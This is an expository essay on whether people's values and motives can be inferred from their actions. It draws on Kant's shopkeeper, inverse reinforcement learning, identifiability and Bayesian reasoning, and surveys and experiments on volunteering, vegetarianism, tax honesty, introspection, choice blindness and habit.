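# Can values be inferred from actions when different motives produce the same behavior?

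## What it means for different motives to produce the same action

People often do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer who sees only the action may be unable to tell which reason led to it. Immanuel Kant gave the standard example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, including inexperienced customers. The shopkeeper may charge this price out of duty, because overcharging is wrong, or out of self-interest, because a reputation for cheating would ruin the business.

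This difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer values from behavior. Economists try to infer people's preferences from their purchases. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) work on value learning, which is any method an AI system uses to estimate what people value from evidence about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx notes that most such methods start from behavior, and he also discusses what to do about values that people never get to act on.

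Kant seems to have thought the shopkeeper an easy case. In the passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, he writes that duty and self-interest are easy to tell apart when the person has no direct liking for the action, and much harder when they do. That judgment must rest on common knowledge about trade, since the shopkeeper charges the same price from either motive. Later in the same work, in the older English version titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals (Part 2)*, Kant denies that experience can establish with complete certainty even one case of acting purely from duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have caused the action. He thought this true of one's own actions too, since even the strictest self-examination never gets fully behind "the secret springs of action". He denies only certainty, so some guesses about motives can still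 be better than others.

### Motive, value and preference

A motive is the consideration that moves someone to act on a given occasion. Philosophers use a similar idea, the motivating reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines as a reason that the agent sees as favoring the action and acts on. The entry distinguishes this from a normative reason, which really does favor the action. For example, reducing child obesity might be a good reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, but the government might pass the tax partly because a few ministers have invested in a firm whose low-sugar drinks would benefit. A motive can differ from a motivating reason, since Kant's hidden self-love could move a shopkeeper who would sincerely deny it.

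A value is something a person cares about across occasions and would stand by on reflection. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Understanding values* (2022), likewise defines values as transcending specific actions and situations, and says that each person orders them by importance. Material on human values from the European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. A shopkeeper can value honesty and still, on a particular day, keep prices fair only out of fear of a rival that has opened across the street. Schwartz adds that almost any action bears on several values at once and that the trade-off among them guides it. A single action is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

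A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may rest on several motives and beliefs together. The econometrician Charles Manski points out in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life* that a choice reveals only that the person likes the chosen option at least as much as every other option available to them. It doesn't reveal how they rank the other options. For example, a shopkeeper's decision to charge a fair price doesn't show whether they would rather overcharge by a penny or by a pound.

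Usage in the literature is looser than this. De Font-Reaulx, for example, applies "value" to any outcome a person cares about and invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference".

### When two motives are each enough

Suppose duty alone would lead the shopkeeper to charge fairly, and so would self-interest alone. Philosophers call such an action overdetermined. Richard Henson argued in *What Kant might have said* that Kant did not seem to notice this possibility, and Kant's interpreters have debated what he should have said about it.

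*Kant on duty in the groundwork* sets out the main positions. For Henson, an action has moral worth if duty would have been sufficient to produce it. Barbara Herman asks instead whether duty was the primary motive. Noa Latham objects that it makes no sense to have several motives for an action and be moved by only one of them, and concludes that Kant must have meant duty as the sole motive. If Latham is right, an action with several motives has no single real motive for better evidence to reveal.

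Herman's account implies that observers cannot always tell from an action whether duty guided it. Pomona College's *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), a set of lecture notes on her 1981 article, explains that she treats duty mainly as a limiting condition. The shopkeeper wants to make money, checks whether the plan for doing so would be wrong, and drops it if it would. If the plan is innocent, the shopkeeper acts just as they would have without the motive of duty.

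If, as a simplification, each motive is either absent or strong enough to produce the action alone, there are four possible shopkeepers: one with only duty, one with only self-interest, one with both and one with neither. A fair price rules out only the shopkeeper with neither. The others would behave differently only if circumstances changed. On Herman's reading, the purely self-interested one would cheat given a chance to get away with it. But if each motive is too weak to produce the action without the other, a fair price means that both are present. So the observer also has to know how the motives combine, and can't learn that from the price either.

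### The shopkeeper as a model of repeated choice

AI researchers usually model such cases as a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated choice. An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, representing how much the agent wants it. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action.

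Suppose the town trusts the shopkeeper at the start. A day of fair prices earns 1. A day of overcharging earns 3, but the town finds out and the shop has no customers from the next day on. Each day's earnings count for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Charging fairly forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while overcharging is worth 3, so a shopkeeper who wants only money does best to charge fairly. A second shopkeeper's reward function doesn't include money. It gives 0 for a fair price and −1 for an overcharge. This shopkeeper also does best to charge fairly, so a customer who came in every day for thirty years would see no difference between the two.

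The money-minded shopkeeper's honesty depends on patience. If the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, fair dealing is worth only 2, and the shopkeeper overcharges despite having the same reward function.

The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner in the example calculates perfectly, but real shopkeepers miscount, forget and give in to temptation.

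In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an observed policy or from samples of behavior. It assumes, as de Font-Reaulx puts it, that the person acts effectively to get what they want. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, since infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behavior. Some of the alternatives are trivial, since doubling every reward changes nothing. Others, such as those that potential shaping produces, move reward between moments without changing the best policy.

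A reward function can also predict someone's behavior well and still misdescribe their motive. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she actually cares about not catching the flu. Similarly, a program given only the money-minded shopkeeper's fair prices could assign the reward to fairness itself, wrongly suggesting that the shopkeeper acts from duty.

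### From behavior back to motive

All this fits in one line. Behavior is the output of a function with four inputs:

behavior = *f*(motives, beliefs, planner, circumstances)

Any of the inputs can lead people with different motives to the same action. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. A shopkeeper who meant to overcharge may charge the correct price after adding up wrongly or noticing a price inspector in the queue.

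Inferring motives from behavior means inverting *f*, which is possible only if the motives are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the general condition that the relation between the quantity sought and the observation must be injective, so that no two candidates fit the same observation. One of the paper's examples is squaring. Both 2 and −2 have the square 4, so the square alone does not determine the number. It does if we assume in advance that the number is not negative, but that assumption does not come from the observation.

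Basse and Bojinov also distinguish between identifying a quantity everywhere and identifying it at one particular observation. Zero, for example, has only one square root even when negative numbers are allowed. Similarly, a fair price is compatible with both duty and self-interest, but a deliberate overcharge by someone who knows it is wrong excludes duty as the motive on that occasion. When data rule out some candidates but leave more than one, the quantity is partially identified. The fair price, for instance, ruled out a shopkeeper with neither motive.

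An observer can fail to recover a motive for three separate reasons. The most basic is that different motives give the same behavior. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call this goal-policy aliasing. A common laboratory task contains a clean example. In the dictator game one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, observe that when the sum is fixed, giving to the other player and reducing the gap between the players are the same act. A simple version of their utility function makes the overlap exact. Let the chooser put weight *v* on their own payoff and *w* on the other player's, and subtract *g* for every dollar by which they come out ahead. There are 10 dollars to divide, and the chooser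 keeps *x*, which is at least half. The split is then worth

*vx* + *w*(10 − *x*) − *g*(2*x* − 10) = (*v* − *w* − 2*g*)*x* + 10*w* + 10*g*

The last two terms are the same for every split, so the choice depends only on *v* − *w* − 2*g*. Someone with *w* = 0.2 and *g* = 0 is mildly generous, while someone with *w* = 0 and *g* = 0.1 doesn't care about the other player but dislikes being ahead. If they value their own money equally, they will make the same choices throughout the experiment.

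People can also express the same opinion while prioritizing different values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes two survey participants who said in very similar words that they wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but whose own annotations showed different value priorities. The study looked for such pairs, so it shows that they exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

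A different failure arises when the behaviors differ but look alike to the observer. For example, one shopkeeper tests the scales every morning and another never does, but the observer sees only the receipts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this policy-trajectory ambiguity, where a trajectory is the sequence of states the observer sees. They measure it over a single period of observation, so their figure includes policies whose outcome distributions differ but overlap. Observing many such periods, with the goal unchanged, would distinguish those policies, but not policies whose visible outcomes have exactly the same distribution.

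Or there may be too little data, such as only two visits to a shop. More observations of the same kind solve only this problem. Economists have recognized this since Tjalling Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), which split inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probabilities that generate them, and then from those probabilities to the behavior underneath. A bigger sample helps with the first step. Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that problems at the second step can be solved only with stronger assumptions or different kinds of data. His lecture on everyday identification problems compares them to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Without some knowledge of optics, an observer can't tell which one causes the other to move, no matter how many times they watch.

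### A gift at the door

Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose a householder gives 20 dollars to a charity collector at the door, and there are three possible motives: the donor cares about the cause, wants to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, or enjoys giving. In the invented figures below, the priors are the observer's probabilities for each motive before the door opens, and each motive leads to a gift with probability 0.8.

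| Motive | Prior | Chance of a gift | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the cause | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Avoids embarrassment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Enjoys giving | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each motive once the observer has seen the gift. It multiplies each motive's prior by the chance of a gift under that motive, then divides by the overall chance of a gift. Both chances are 0.8 here, so they cancel and the posterior equals the prior. The same happens after ten gifts in ten visits, where both chances are 0.8 to the tenth power, assuming the motive stays the same and the visits are otherwise independent. Refusals cancel too, because each has a 0.2 chance under every motive. The odds among the three motives would change only in a situation where the motives gave different chances of a gift.

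The gift is still informative if the observer didn't already know that the householder had one of the three motives. Suppose half of all householders are indifferent and give with probability 0.05, while the other half are divided among the three motives in the same proportions as before. After a gift, the probability that the householder is indifferent falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. The three motives share the remaining 0.94, still in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. The observer has learned a good deal about whether the householder has one of these motives, but nothing about which one.

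Stanley and colleagues use the same rule to model how people judge one another, but apply it to a continuous range of motives. Their observer starts with a spread of beliefs about how much a stranger cares about their own payoff, other people's payoffs and inequality, and reweights those beliefs after each choice the stranger makes. This model matched participants' predictions better than the non-Bayesian alternatives did. But updating can distinguish motives only if they predict different choices, and Stanley and colleagues warn that if a utility function conflates motives, a learning model built on it will too.

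### How many bits behavior can carry

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show a limit on what any observer can learn about a person's goal from behavior. Their paper concerns the power that people keep when they work alongside AI systems, but the result is general. A person holds one of several candidate goals, hidden from the observer, and acts on a policy that depends on that goal. Two goals belong to the same behavior class if they lead to the same policy in every course of events that can actually arise. Goals that would produce different actions only in situations the person can never meet are therefore in the same class. The goal affects the visible trajectory only through the policy, so the trajectory can at most reveal the class, not which goal within it the person holds.

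The measure is entropy, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to settle something unknown. Write *G* for the goal, *Z* for its behavior class and *ξ* for the trajectory. Then

information about *G* in *ξ* = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *ξ*) ≤ H(*Z*)

where H(*Z*) is the entropy of the class beforehand and H(*Z* | *ξ*) is what remains of it after watching. Behavior reveals no more bits about goals than the entropy of the set of behaviors that the goals induce.

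An observer needs about 6.6 bits of information to identify one goal among 100 equally likely ones. If the goals lead to only two behaviors, the observer learns at most 1 bit from seeing which one occurs. That maximum requires 50 goals to lead to each behavior, which still leaves 50 goals to choose from. If 90 goals lead to one behavior and 10 to the other, the observer learns only about 0.47 bits on average. The donor example is the extreme case. The uncertainty over the three motives is about 1.5 bits, but all three produce the same policy, so the observer learns nothing about the motive from the gift.

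The bound depends on the observer's list of goals and the probabilities attached to them, and nobody has such a list for a human being. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by instructing a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters in a grid world. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from Lawful Good to Chaotic Evil. The belief systems are closer to values in the sense used here. Starace and Soule then trained classifiers to infer both from the record of play. The classifiers recovered 1.95 of 2.00 bits for motivations and 0.52 of 3.17 bits for belief systems. They identified the correct belief system 34% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

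Some of that gap is probably due to the classifiers. An older type of network managed only 24% on belief systems, so 0.52 bits is a minimum for the information in the behavior, and a better classifier might extract more. Starace and Soule, however, stress aliasing: an agent that helps another may be acting from altruism, expecting a favor in return or building a coalition. The link between an agent's assigned character and its conduct was also weaker than its label implies. When a prison warden offered one Chaotic Evil agent power over helpless prisoners, it reported the abuse to the authorities, explaining that the sobbing sounded urgent. A Lawful Good agent, offered a similar bargain by a corrupt officer, exposed him publicly. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training steered even its villains towards protective actions. That training was not among the motives the classifiers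 were trying to recover.

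## What surveys show about people's motives, and how far to trust them

When different motives could explain the same act, researchers can ask people why they acted. The answers add evidence beyond the act if people know their own motives and are willing to report them. Psychologists and pollsters have asked volunteers, vegetarians, donors and taxpayers, and people often give very different reasons for the same act.

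### Six reasons to volunteer

*Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers* (Clary, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) introduced the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a list of 30 possible reasons for volunteering. The reasons fall into six groups of five, and each group represents a function, or purpose, that volunteering can serve for the volunteer. Respondents rate how important or accurate each reason is for them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and their score for a function is the average of its five ratings.

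Clary and colleagues first gave the inventory to 467 active volunteers at five organizations in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They then gave it to 535 psychology students. The 213 students who had never volunteered rated how important each reason would be for them. A later study in the series covered 61 older volunteers at a hospital in Indiana.

| Function | Example of a reason | Adult volunteers (average age 41) | Students (average age 21) | Hospital volunteers (average age 70) |
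|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Compassion for people in need | 5.82 | 5.37 | 6.04 |
| Understanding | Learning from hands-on experience | 4.91 | 5.13 | 4.36 |
| Enhancement | Feeling better about oneself | 4.27 | 4.64 | 4.98 |
| Career | Making useful business contacts | 2.74 | 4.54 | 1.42 |
| Protective | Escaping one's own troubles | 2.61 | 3.25 | 3.92 |
| Social | Having friends who volunteer | 2.59 | 2.95 | 3.90 |

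All three groups rated values highest. They differed most on career, which mattered to students almost as much as feeling better about themselves but hardly at all to the hospital volunteers. People within a group differed too. Among the adult volunteers, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's score lies from the average) was 1.0 for values and 1.6 for career. So most of them agreed that they cared about the people they helped, but only some were also building a career.

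The number six is partly a choice. Clary and colleagues grouped answers that tended to rise and fall together, and six groups fitted the data better than five and about as well as seven. They expected other numbers for particular kinds of volunteering, and earlier research on AIDS volunteers had found five.

### Reasons for eating less meat

Hopwood, Bleidorn and colleagues (2020), in *Health, environmental, and animal rights motives for vegetarian eating*, built a similar questionnaire about diet. It lists 15 reasons for eating less meat or fewer animal products (four about health, five about the environment and six about animal rights) and uses the same kind of scale from 1 to 7. They gave it to 1,006 American undergraduates, 1,004 paid online workers and 5,478 Dutch adults. The three samples' average scores ranged from 5.7 to 5.9 for health, 4.2 to 4.8 for the environment and 4.3 to 5.3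 for animal rights. The undergraduates and online workers were also asked to rank the three kinds of reason. Of the 1,826 who answered, 75% put health first, 14% the environment and 12% animal rights.

However, only 97 of the 2,010 people in the first two samples described themselves as vegetarian or vegan, and respondents were told to rate the reasons even if they had no intention of changing their diet. Most of them were therefore rating reasons that sounded good to them. Those reasons aren't motives in the sense used here, because they hadn't led these respondents to do anything.

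Vegans in the three samples rated all three reasons for eating less meat higher than other respondents did. The gap was about half a standard deviation for health, one for animal rights and 1.3 for the environment. Health is the reason most people would give for eating less meat, but the other two better distinguish vegans from other respondents.

*Self‐Reported Adherence to Vegetarian and Vegan Diets*, a survey of 1,494 people in Bavaria published in 2025, found the same pattern. Health was a priority in choosing food for 92% of vegetarians and vegans, but also for 77% of people who ate meat. The environment was a priority for 60% and 13%, respectively.

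### Several motives in one person

In their short guide *The Functional Approach to Volunteers' Motivations*, Clary and Snyder assume that different people may do similar things for different reasons, and that one person may have several reasons at once. Average scores for each motive can't distinguish these two cases. If half of all volunteers cared only about helping and half only about their careers, the average scores for the two motives would be equal, as they would if everyone cared about both equally.

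Sometimes percentages are enough to show that motives overlap. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regularly surveys taxpayers about what influences them to report and pay their taxes honestly. In its *Comprehensive Taxpayer Attitude Survey* (2020), 92% said that personal integrity influenced them somewhat or a great deal, 77% said so about avoiding interest and penalties, and 68% said so about their ability to pay. *Most U.S. taxpayers believe tax cheating is wrong* (2021), a post on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, reports that the survey had 2,017 responses, collected online and by telephone. Since 8% didn't choose integrity and 23% didn't choose penalties, at most 31% left out either one, so at least 69% chose both. The same arithmetic shows that at least 37% chose all three, and that at least 52% of the Bavarian vegetarians and vegans gave priority to both health and the environment.

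The tax figures also show how much people's answers depend on the options listed. In the edition the IRS published in March 2020, integrity again came first, at 93%, but the next reasons were reporting by third parties such as employers (66%) and fear of an audit (62%). Penalties would have come second if as many people had chosen them as in November, so the difference probably came more from a change in the options than from a change in taxpayers. Ability to pay is a circumstance rather than a motive. By December 2024 the IRS was asking people separately how motivated they felt to file an accurate return and how capable they felt of doing so.

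People who rated one motive highly also tended to rate others highly. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, and it would be negative if people who cared more about one motive cared less about another. Clary and colleagues found an average correlation between motives of .34 among adult volunteers and .41 among students. Hopwood and colleagues found correlations of .57 to .70 between environmental and animal rights motives. Some of this may come from respondents who give high ratings to everything, so it doesn't prove that the motives themselves go together.

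Some questionnaires are designed to record only one motive per person, even when people have several. *Motivations matter*, a study of vegetarians' psychological health, asked vegetarians to choose the main reason they were still vegetarian from a list of ten. It classed those who chose animal rights or the environment as moral vegetarians, and those who chose physical health or weight control as health vegetarians. This is useful for comparing groups, but it puts someone who cares almost equally about animals and their own health into only one of them.

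The reasons can also change while the diet stays the same. *Insect Consumption Attitudes among Vegans, Non-Vegan Vegetarians, and Omnivores* reviews research in which vegetarians typically added new concerns to their original ones over the years. A person who stopped eating meat for health reasons at 20 may continue at 40 mainly out of concern for animals, and an observer who saw only the meals would not notice the change.

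The largest surveys tend to use the broadest categories. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report 2026* surveyed more than 60,000 people in 105 countries, 61% of whom had given money in the past year to people in need, to charity or for religious reasons. According to the foundation, two-thirds in the previous year's report said they gave to try to make a difference. A donor who cares about the cause and one who enjoys giving could both truthfully say that, so the figure shows that people widely accept this description of giving but leaves their motives mostly open.

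### Why a high rating doesn't show that a motive was needed

We can't tell from a motive's importance rating whether someone would have acted without it. Suppose people rate the strength of each reason out of 7, and volunteer whenever the total reaches 8. One volunteer has 6 for compassion, 5 for learning and 4 for self-esteem. Without compassion, the total would drop from 15 to 9, so this person would still volunteer, even though compassion is their strongest reason. Another volunteer has 6 for compassion and 2 for the company of friends. If the friends left, the total would drop from 8 to 6 and this person would stay at home, so the weaker reason was necessary.

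Clary and colleagues gave the inventory to 369 business students in Minnesota who had to do 40 hours of community service to get their degrees. Whatever these students said about compassion or their careers, they would have done the service anyway because the university required it. Their reasons may have influenced where they served and how they felt about it.

A high rating also doesn't show that a motive was enough to produce the act. Among Bavarian meat-eaters, 77% gave priority to health, so caring about health isn't enough to make people vegetarian.

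The wording of many items makes this worse. The items for values in the volunteering inventory include "I feel compassion toward people in need", and the diet questionnaire includes "My health is important to me". Such statements can be true of a person without having influenced what that person did. Researchers could instead ask people whether they would have acted without a given motive, but people would then be predicting their behavior in a situation they hadn't faced. Researchers can avoid relying on that prediction by changing the situation and observing what people do.

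### Stated motives and later behavior

Clary and colleagues tested whether stated motives are more than talk by checking whether they predict anything else. They had 59 students fill in the inventory and then place six brochures for a volunteer fair along a one-meter scale, according to how much each motivated them to volunteer. Each brochure appealed to one function. The career brochure, for example, advertised contacts and a stronger résumé.

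For four of the six brochures, only the matching score helped predict the rating. The correlations were .51 for enhancement, .48 for understanding, .39 for protective and .35 for values. Squaring these correlations shows that stated motives accounted for 12% to 26% of the variation in students' ratings of these brochures. Both the career and understanding scores predicted ratings of the career brochure, and no score predicted ratings of the social one.

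Hopwood and colleagues did a similar test with 739 undergraduates and three flyers from the Vegan Society. The environmental motive correlated .45 with a favorable response to the environmental flyer, and the animal rights motive correlated .42 with a favorable response to the animal rights flyer. The health motive correlated only .17 with the response to the health flyer, which the environmental motive predicted better, at .32. So the motive that most people ranked first was the least useful for predicting how they would react to an appeal. Both teams measured what people thought of an appeal, but not whether anyone went on to volunteer or changed what they ate.

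Evidence about persistence is weaker. The business students rated their motives at the start of the compulsory service course. Twelve weeks later, they reported what they had gained from the work and how likely they were to be volunteering in one, three and five years. Clary and colleagues predicted that students who cared about a function and received the matching benefit would be the most likely to continue. The results supported this for all six functions, but the effects were small, with correlations of about .12 to .19 for long-term plans.

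The averages also give little reason to think that the match between motive and benefit mattered. Among students who cared a lot about enhancement, those who gained a sense of accomplishment rated their long-term intentions at 4.86 out of 7, and those who didn't at 4.45. Among students who cared little about it, the figures were 4.81 and 4.00. The benefit went with stronger intentions in both groups, and the difference was larger among those who cared little about enhancement. For the other five functions too, the benefit made roughly as much difference whether or not students had rated the motive highly.

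Clary and colleagues measured the students' intentions and left it to later research to find out whether they really continued. They cite two earlier studies in which concern for others predicted whether volunteers completed their expected period of service. Volunteering Australia's *Understanding Motivations to Volunteer*, a later review, suggests that people may stay if they feel they are fulfilling their main motives, but it describes the role of multiple motives and their stability over time as open questions.

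### Explaining one's own choices

These modest correlations could mean that motives have a modest effect, or that people report them badly. Small and Cook, in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, list five ways a stated reason can be inaccurate. People may deceive the interviewer, misremember, make their reasons sound more sensible than they were, describe something unplanned as intentional, or name a single motive when they had several.

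Psychologists have also questioned whether people know their own motives. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct knowledge of what caused their choices and explain them with the same general theories they would apply to a stranger's. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

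Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this was an unfair test. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper saw only their own choice. The shoppers may also have been right that they wanted good stockings, even though they didn't detect a statistical bias in their choices. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 position had gone too far, though he still held that people make up plausible explanations for mental processes they can't observe.

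The best recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices, and calculated how closely each participant's reported weights correlated with the estimated ones. The average correlation was .80 in the first study, .86 in the second, and .57 in a third that used real movies.

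About half of the participants in the housing studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. When Morris and colleagues excluded these participants, the correlations dropped only slightly, to .75, .82 and .52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

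To test whether people explain themselves as a stranger would, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The participants' own reports still explained more of the variation in the estimated weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for movies. The result surprised the 147 decision scientists whom Morris and colleagues consulted, who had predicted an average correlation of .44 for the housing studies.

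The conditions were unusually favorable, though. The nine attributes were on the screen, the questions came right after the choices, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Farber (2026), in a student thesis, found a much weaker match for food. His 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that also varied on nine attributes, and the top of their stated ranking matched the top of the ranking implied by their choices in only 12.9% of cases. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because 27 choices are not many for estimating nine weights. But people also choose food far more often than homes, and probably with less thought.

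Accuracy also varied greatly among Morris and colleagues' participants, from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people believed they had, reliably predicted who would be accurate. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to deal with such differences. In their model, survey answers are imprecise because people know themselves imperfectly, and each person's precision can be estimated from the pattern of their answers. In their experiments and surveys, answers explained more when the analysis accounted for this precision.

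### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found in 2005 that people will also explain choices they never made, an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards.

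People who didn't notice that the face they chose had been swapped for another explained why they preferred the new one, sometimes citing a feature that their original choice lacked. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. An interviewer therefore can't tell whether a reason is true from how fluently or confidently someone gives it.

The reasons people gave for their real choices may still have been true. A person could know why they preferred a face while looking at it and forget a few seconds later, when holding a different photograph. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested this in 2013 by having an interviewer help people recall, step by step, how they had chosen before asking them to explain the choice. With this help, participants detected most of the swaps.

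People might not care much about photographs of strangers, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed moral opinions instead. Their questionnaire secretly reversed some of the statements people had just rated. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said. This matters for surveys of motives because they also rely on people rating statements.

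### Flattering answers

People may also know their motive and report a nobler one. In surveys this is called social desirability bias, and it could explain why compassion is the top motive volunteers report and integrity the top motive taxpayers report. It can also reverse a comparison between groups. Medical Xpress (2016) describes research by Anne Böckler and colleagues in which women's self-ratings for helpfulness and generosity were higher than men's, but men scored higher on measures of actual behavior.

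*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) measures how accurately people report their motives. In five experiments with 2,191 people, the researchers compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences implied by their choices. Some choices involved benefits to other people, where participants might want to look good. The reports matched the choices closely with or without such benefits, and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers shifted participants' social preferences, the reports shifted too.

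The distortion was concentrated among people whose motives departed from their own standards, who tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others. So a shopkeeper who is comfortable acting from self-interest may well admit to charging fair prices for the sake of the business. A shopkeeper who believes in acting from duty but acts from self-interest is the most likely to give a misleading answer.

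Social desirability also doesn't always keep people from admitting to unflattering motives. In a survey for the agency that imposes tax penalties, more than three-quarters of the taxpayers said the penalties influenced them.

### Habits explained as goals

Sometimes none of the motives on a questionnaire is the main cause of a behavior. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022), Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood asked 112 American college students what led them to drink coffee, and the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week, as Miller describes in *Wake up and smell the habit*. Habit turned out to be as strong an influence as tiredness.

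A second experiment, with 809 adults online, created the habit through practice. Participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory, to change their mood, and then did a task in which they repeatedly pressed one of two keys. The researchers then asked them to help by doing extra trials. They answered with the same keys, one meaning "yes" and the other "no." People who had practiced mainly on the "no" key refused more often than people who had practiced equally on both, but they tended to attribute their decision to their mood.

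Participants made the same mistake when Mazar and Wood paid them for accuracy, so they probably weren't just being careless or polite. They also made it when explaining other people's behavior, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people draw on a general theory of behavior, in this case one that leaves out habit. Such a theory misses much of what people do. *Underestimating Habits*, a student thesis, cites an earlier study by Wood and colleagues in which 43% of everyday behaviors were habitual.

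The students were partly right, since tiredness did make them more likely to drink coffee. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that habits are triggered regardless of a person's goals but can operate alongside them, so someone can drink a cup of coffee both out of habit and to stay awake. The question is also ambiguous. Someone who began drinking coffee to stay awake can truthfully give that as the reason for their habit, even if they now pour a cup every morning without noticing whether they are tired.

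In the formula for behavior given earlier, habit is part of the planner. The person refused to help because of a habitual finger movement, so an observer could not learn from the refusal how much they valued helping. An observer who inferred selfishness would have been wrong, and so would one who believed the explanation about mood.

### How much a stated reason adds to the act

The example of the householder who gave 20 dollars at the door shows how to weigh an answer. We couldn't tell from the gift which of the three motives the householder had, because each was equally likely to produce it. Suppose the collector asks why the householder gave, and the chance of each answer depends on the motive. The figures below are again invented.

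| Motive | Probability after the gift | Chance of answering "I care about the cause" | Probability after that answer | Chance of answering "I was embarrassed to refuse" | Probability after that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the cause | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Avoids embarrassment | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Enjoys giving | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

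The flattering answer raises the probability that the donor cares about the cause from 0.5 to 0.6, because most donors with other motives would say the same thing. The admission of embarrassment is much stronger evidence, since few donors with other motives would make it. The calculation is the same whether the other donors are lying or mistaken about their own motives. If they claimed to care about the cause as often as donors who really did, the answer would provide no evidence of motive beyond the gift itself.

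The experiments suggest that a stated reason deserves considerable weight when someone gives it right after a deliberate choice between options they could compare, and when it doesn't make them look good. It deserves little weight when it is a respectable explanation for a routine act. Asking again doesn't help much. When 65 students completed the volunteering inventory twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated between .64 and .78, but they could have given the same flattering or mistaken answers both times.

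Another limit of the favorable studies is that they can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same choices. Morris and colleagues checked people's reports against their choices, as did *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. If a renter reports caring a lot about location, 100 choices between homes can confirm that, but not whether the renter wants a short commute or an impressive address if both would lead to the same homes. To believe the renter about that, an observer has to assume that someone who reports accurately where their choices can be checked also does so where they can't.

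## What a pattern of choices reveals: revealed preference and its critics

Economists have long been wary of asking people why they act. Many prefer to study only what people choose and to infer from that how they rank the options. This approach, called revealed preference, began as an attempt to do without psychology.

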